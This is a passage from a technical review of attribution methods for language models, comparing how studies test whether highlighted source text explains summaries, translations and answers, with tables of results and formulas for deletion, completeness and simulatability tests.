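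| Summariser | Text given as the source | Supported, as highlighted | Supported, as rewritten | Length in content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all the articles | 82.2% | 84.5% | 1,682 |
| Ordinary | LAQuer, prompted | 62.5% | 49.7% | 32 |
| Ordinary | LAQuer, internal vectors | 18.0% | 13.1% | 28 |
| Attribute First | passages for the whole sentence | 80.3% | 58.0% | 33 |
| Attribute First | LAQuer, prompted | 71.5% | 42.4% | 15 |
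| Attribute First | LAQuer, internal vectors | 28.6% | 13.2% | 12 |

Prompting reduced the reading from 1,682 content words to 32, but the passages fully supported only about half of the rewritten facts, and 39% in a small manual check. The passages often left out the wider subject. For example, they covered the "issues" in the Kavanaugh hearings but didn't mention the Supreme Court. Selecting passages before writing improved support for the facts as highlighted but not as rewritten, because the selected passages often lacked this background too. Prompting did better on long answers to questions, where the passages supported 65.4% of the rewritten facts from an ordinary generator.

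All of LAQuer's tests measure whether the source text a method finds supports the summary. The poor results for internal vectors therefore show that this method is bad at finding evidence, but they don't show whether it can find what caused the model to write the summary as it did. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which uses attention to trace summaries of radiology reports and medical conversations, has the same problem. Its reference answers are the source sentences that Claude Opus 4.6 judged to support each part of the summary. If the attention correctly pointed to a sentence that the summariser had misread, the test would count this as an error.

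### Attribution before writing

Another approach restricts what the model can draw on when it writes. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from 2023 in which a program extracted important sentences and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. Analysts found full support for these summaries more often than for those GPT-3.5 wrote directly from the documents. The comparison is biased towards the paraphrases, because for one data set the analysts saw three sentences from an extract of about five.

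In *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026), a language model splits the source documents into single claims, each with an exact quotation, and the system groups equivalent claims from different documents. The model then writes the summary from a selection of these groups and marks each sentence with the groups it used. The system drops any sentence without a valid marker, so every remaining sentence can be traced to a source passage. Guan stresses that this does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

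When several documents supported a fact, the system found 64% of the sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First. People took 9 seconds to check a claim, compared with 31 seconds when citations pointed to whole passages, though much of that difference came from the citations being shorter. Guan also tested adding citations after writing the summary, with everything else unchanged. Citation precision was nearly as high, at 79% compared with 84%, but 11% of the sentences received no citation.

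The system gives the model only the selected claims to write the summary from, so a cited claim that supports a sentence is more likely to be the one the model used. The model could still write a sentence from one claim and cite another, or add something it learned in training. The checks would not reveal this if the cited passage happened to support the sentence.

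## How can one tell whether such an explanation is right?

A reader can check whether a passage supports a summary, but not whether the summariser used that passage. The same problem arises with translations, parses and answer spans. Human annotations, such as word alignments, record what people consider relevant rather than what the model used.

An explanation can be checked against a true answer only in special cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted the link between "However" and "tu" in their training data, so they knew what SOCRAT should find. In a linear model, one can calculate each input's contribution exactly. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on such a model and recovered the correct attributions almost perfectly. This ruled out a programming error but did not show that the method works on a language model.

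Researchers test something that should be true if the explanation is right. For example, the output's probability should fall when they remove the words the explanation highlights.

### Deletion and insertion curves

RISE, the removal test that Walker and Ewetz used for CAGE, measures the area under a deletion curve. The curve should fall early if the ranking is good. An insertion curve starts with every word masked and restores the highest-scoring words first, so a good ranking makes it rise early.

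For a long output, Yuan and colleagues score the average token rather than the whole text:

$$f(X) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big)$$

They then rescale the curve to run from 1 for the full input to 0 for the fully masked one. If *f* falls from 0.60 to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 as three groups of words are masked, the rescaled curve is 1, 0.25, 0.05, 0. A worse ranking might give 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20, which becomes 1, 0.88, 0.50, 0 after rescaling.

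With this version, a method that correctly identifies a word that counts against the output can do worse than one that overlooks it. Yuan and colleagues rank words by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so they remove a word with a large negative score early. Removing it raises the output's probability, but they don't let the deletion curve rise, so the curve stays flat. Liang and colleagues use the signs when they compute RISE, so their test removes opposing words last.

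Nguyen's rule that a test should change only what could receive attribution applies to both curves. Suppose we ask which English word accounts for "noir", given the French words before it. The test may delete "black" but not "chien", and it must rescore "noir" in the original translation.

### Completeness and deletion can disagree

One can check an explanation for completeness without deleting anything. One compares the sum of the attributions with the change in the target score and expresses the gap as a percentage of that change. Nguyen summed the gaps and the changes separately over all output tokens before dividing, so that tokens with tiny changes did not dominate.

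On his mixture-of-experts model, the gap was large and did not shrink steadily with more integration steps. Its median over 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When he prevented switching between sub-networks by holding their selection fixed, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. On Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, it fell from 97% with one step to 18% with 256. During generation, Steerling-8B settles the order in which it fills the blanks, and the attribution reuses that order, so no such switching occurs. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

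Yet the rankings from the mixture-of-experts model did well on the other test, beating random orderings for 91% of output tokens with deletion and 78% with insertion. The completeness gap correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). An explanation can pass one test and fail the other because completeness depends on the total of the scores, while deletion depends on their order. For example, giving the entire change in score to the first word of every prompt would satisfy completeness but explain nothing. However, random orderings are easy to beat, and Nguyen changed only 12 positions per token.

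### What deletion tests miss

Deletion tests and planted evidence can also rank methods differently. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to find eight facts hidden in a long text. DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens contained 13.6% of the planted text, compared with 1.2% for Information Flow Routes (IFR). But IFR had the better deletion score on RISE, 0.371 against 0.429 (lower is better). The planted sentences contain the answers, while RISE rescores the full response, including reasoning that may depend on other parts of the input.

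To avoid the unnatural texts that deletion produces, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test, which sets each token's embedding to zero at random. For sufficiency, the chance of keeping a token equals its attribution score; for comprehensiveness, the chance of removing it does. The test then compares the model's predictions for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

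The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that do not overlap at all.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified a bias in this test. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two agree completely on the words' relative importance, but the sufficiency test keeps 1.8 words on average for the first method and 0.6 for the second. The first method will probably win simply because the model sees more of the input. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power *α*, chosen so that the average score over the *m* words equals a set value *π*:

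$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency for the Llama and Mistral models tested. The paper's own method did well on comprehensiveness.

They also ran the test in two ways. In one, they let the model recompute its attention after the change, so the result includes the model's adjustments to the missing words. In the other, they held the attention weights at their original values to isolate what the words contributed in the original run.

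When a service returns only text, testing an explanation requires generating new outputs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a test that prompts the model with only the selected sentences, then with everything except them, and checks whether each new text still supports the original statement. On a set of biographies, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method, because the model could write plausible text from memory. A small effect can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model could produce similar text without the source.

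### Rebuilding a translator's choices

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, avoid giving the translator damaged sentences. For each word it predicts, they take the *k* highest-scoring source words and the *k* highest-scoring prefix words. They then train a new model *Q* to predict the translator's choice from these words alone, and measure its perplexity on held-out data:

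$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log Q\big(\hat{y}_t \mid W_t\big)\Big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the word the translator produced and $W_t$ contains the highlighted words. A perplexity of 5.5 means that *Q*'s predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among 5.5 words, and a lower perplexity is better.

These are the results for a German–English Transformer with one source word and one prefix word. For the middle column, Li and colleagues masked all the other words and used the original translator instead of training a new model.

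| Method | Original translator, other words masked | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 54.3 | 5.5 |
| Gradient norm | 193.4 | 10.7 |
| Attention weights | 196.9 | 13.8 |
| Gradient times input | 13,400 | 119.5 |

The translator had never seen such fragments in training, which explains its high perplexities. Its ranking of the methods on a Chinese–English task was also unstable, staying the same in only 75% of resampled test sets, while the trained models' ranking stayed the same in all of them. The trained models also ranked the four methods in the same order on all six translation tasks, with data sets ranging from 167,000 to 40.8 million sentence pairs.

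Unlike the alignment error rate, this test covers every translated word. In three sets of hand-aligned sentences, 5% to 9% of the target words had no counterpart in the source, so the alignment error rate excluded them. One example is "as a result of", which a translator added to connect two clauses. The two measures also gave opposite rankings on one data set, where attention aligned words better than the gradient norm (an error rate of 42.1% against 49.3%) but had the higher perplexity (27.3 against 16.5).

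The test measures how well the translator's choice can be predicted from the highlighted words, but a word can help predict the choice without having influenced it. If two words nearly always occur together, *Q* can predict the translation from either, even if the translator used only one. The test also favours gradients and occlusion, which are calculated for the word the translator chose, over attention weights, which the translator computes before choosing.

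The test may also favour explanations that repeat the same patterns. Occlusion produced 1.62 million distinct combinations of highlighted words and predicted word, compared with 2.62 million for gradient times input. Li and colleagues suggest that this concentration is one reason for occlusion's success. But if a translation model handled one sentence in an unusual way, a faithful explanation would also be unusual, and therefore hard for *Q* to use.

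### Teaching a student translator

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, gave the whole attribution map to a second model, because a better map should help that model more. They used Inseq to compute maps from a trained translator, the teacher, with eight methods. They then trained a student translator from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, and combined the map with the attention scores in the student's encoder by adding, multiplying, averaging or replacing.

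They measured the result with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the word sequences in two translations overlap. The table shows German–English results for multiplication, which worked best. In the first and third columns of figures, the student had to reproduce human translations. In the second, it had to reproduce the teacher's own output, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

| Map given to the student | Marian teacher, human translations | Marian teacher, teacher's output | mBART teacher, human translations |
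|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 66.3 | 28.4 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 66.6 | 28.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 66.5 | 28.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 24.9 |

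Value zeroing removes the vector that one token passes to others through attention and measures how much their representations change. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines to estimate Shapley values. As a control, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried random maps and maps that followed the diagonal, and both lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points, so the gains came from something in the real maps.

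The student did not become a better translator in any practical sense, because at test time it also received a map, which the teacher had computed with access to the finished translation. The map has a column for every target token, so it can reveal the translation's length and which source word each part relates to. Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat the BLEU scores only as a way to compare maps.

A map can help the student without being faithful. For example, accurate alignments from GIZA++ would presumably help a student, even though GIZA++ doesn't use the translation model. The mBART attention map raised BLEU by 12.9 points with multiplication, although it gives the most weight to the last source token for nearly every target word. With addition, it lowered BLEU by 1.1 points.

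Nourbakhsh and colleagues propose that a student benefits from maps it could have produced itself. To test this, they trained another Transformer to predict each method's maps from the source and the translation. The better it predicted a method's top three source tokens for each target token, the more that method's maps helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. This suggests that the test partly measures how well a map suits the student's design, which may favour attention weights because they come from a network of the same type.

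The results also depend on where the maps are inserted and which layer they come from. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues put the maps into the student's cross-attention, which links the translation to the source, most lowered BLEU. They suspect that the student departs from the expected translation as it generates text, so the columns of the map no longer match its words. "Gradient times activation", computed at the last encoder layer, scored 4 points higher than gradient times input, which is the same calculation applied to the embeddings.

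### Predicting answers to new questions

An explanation could also help someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage does not answer. The two questions in each pair concern the same passage. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, predicted a model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

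Hong and Roth took attributions from MExGen and turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation given to the judge | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before it answered | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Top-ranked sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
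| Top-ranked sentence and a top word in it | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's justification after it answered | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Top-ranked text, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Top-ranked word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence improved the predictions by only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered.

It is less clear that the judge learned about the model. The prompts that Hong and Roth print include the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. If the judge had no other access to the passage, a quoted sentence gave it new facts about the subject that could help it answer the second question. The same doubt applies to reasoning, because one model's reasoning helped the judge predict another model's answers almost as well as the other model's own reasoning did. For Qwen, the gain was 22.3 points with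 its own reasoning and 21.8 with Mistral's. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model.

The gains from attributions also depended on the set-up. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the top-ranked sentence improved predictions for Llama by only 3.9 points. Hong and Roth also trained a small student model to imitate each model's answers and explanations, and tested it on the second questions without showing it any explanation. Compared with training on answers alone, adding the top-ranked sentences changed the student's score by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, while adding Llama's reasoning raised it by 15.3 points.

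A faithful explanation might also fail this test because the second question is a random one about the same passage. The sentence that led a model to answer "1932" may be irrelevant to that question. Ye and colleagues' realistic counterfactuals test an explanation more directly, because they change the words it highlights.

### Where the tests agree

Hong and Roth compared only one attribution method, but several other tests cover the same five methods. The table ranks the methods each test included, with 1 as the best. The row for Nourbakhsh and colleagues uses the German–English results for human translations with the Marian teacher.

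| Test | Attention | Integrated gradients | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding translation choices (Li and colleagues) | 3 | – | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Teaching a student translator (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Summaries, 16 tokens shown (Xu and Durrett) | 4 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Summaries, 16 tokens masked (Xu and Durrett) | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
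| Parsing, words removed (Yin and colleagues) | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Parsing, sensitivity (Yin and colleagues) | – | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The most consistent result is that integrated gradients came first or second in every row that includes them. With the mBART teacher and French sentences, however, they scored slightly below the gradient norm, at 37.5 against 38.0 BLEU.

Attention ranks anywhere from first to last among explanation methods, depending on the test. It was clearly the best when a student model received the full attention map, but did worse than the gradient norm when a new model saw only the top-ranked words. Both tests used encoder–decoder translation models, so the difference is not due to the task. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads, and their student model could use the smaller weights as well as the largest.

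Occlusion's results depend on how many words the test uses. It did best when Li and colleagues kept one word from the source and one from the prefix, and worst when Xu and Durrett masked 16 tokens together, probably because occlusion tests words only one at a time.

Some of the disagreement comes from methods that share a name but are calculated differently. Li and colleagues added up the components of gradient times input, keeping their signs, and found that this did far worse than the gradient norm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead took the length of the vector, which scored almost the same as the gradient norm.

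### Do explanations help people?

Controlled studies of whether people make better decisions with an explanation are rare for translation, and the available ones mostly explain a translation's quality rather than the translator's reasons. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to judge 20 Spanish translations of advice about COVID-19. The participants had to decide whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback:

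- Highlights on likely errors, produced by a separate quality-estimation model.
- A short assessment written by a language model.
- Backtranslation, which translates the Spanish back into English.
- A table of questions about the text, with answers from the original and from the backtranslation.

Everything except the highlights significantly improved the participants' decisions, and the table of questions helped most. This is discouraging for the use of attribution maps, which also show their results as coloured words. Someone who can't read Spanish may learn little from seeing that a Spanish word is suspect. Professional translators could make more use of highlights, so the result may not apply to them. The study also used artificial errors, half of the translations were unsafe to share, and the quality of the highlights depended on the model that produced them.

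Feedback can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues in which backtranslation increased users' confidence in a translation but did not improve the text. Ki and colleagues, however, report a 2023 study by Mehandru and colleagues in a clinical setting, where backtranslation was better than quality scores at helping users notice critical errors.

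For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked people which explanations they preferred, and Guan timed people as they checked citations. Neither study tested whether an attribution of the summariser's output helps readers find mistakes in the summary. Yin and Neubig came closer to such a test for generated text when they had people guess GPT-2's next word, but their explanations raised accuracy by only a few percentage points.
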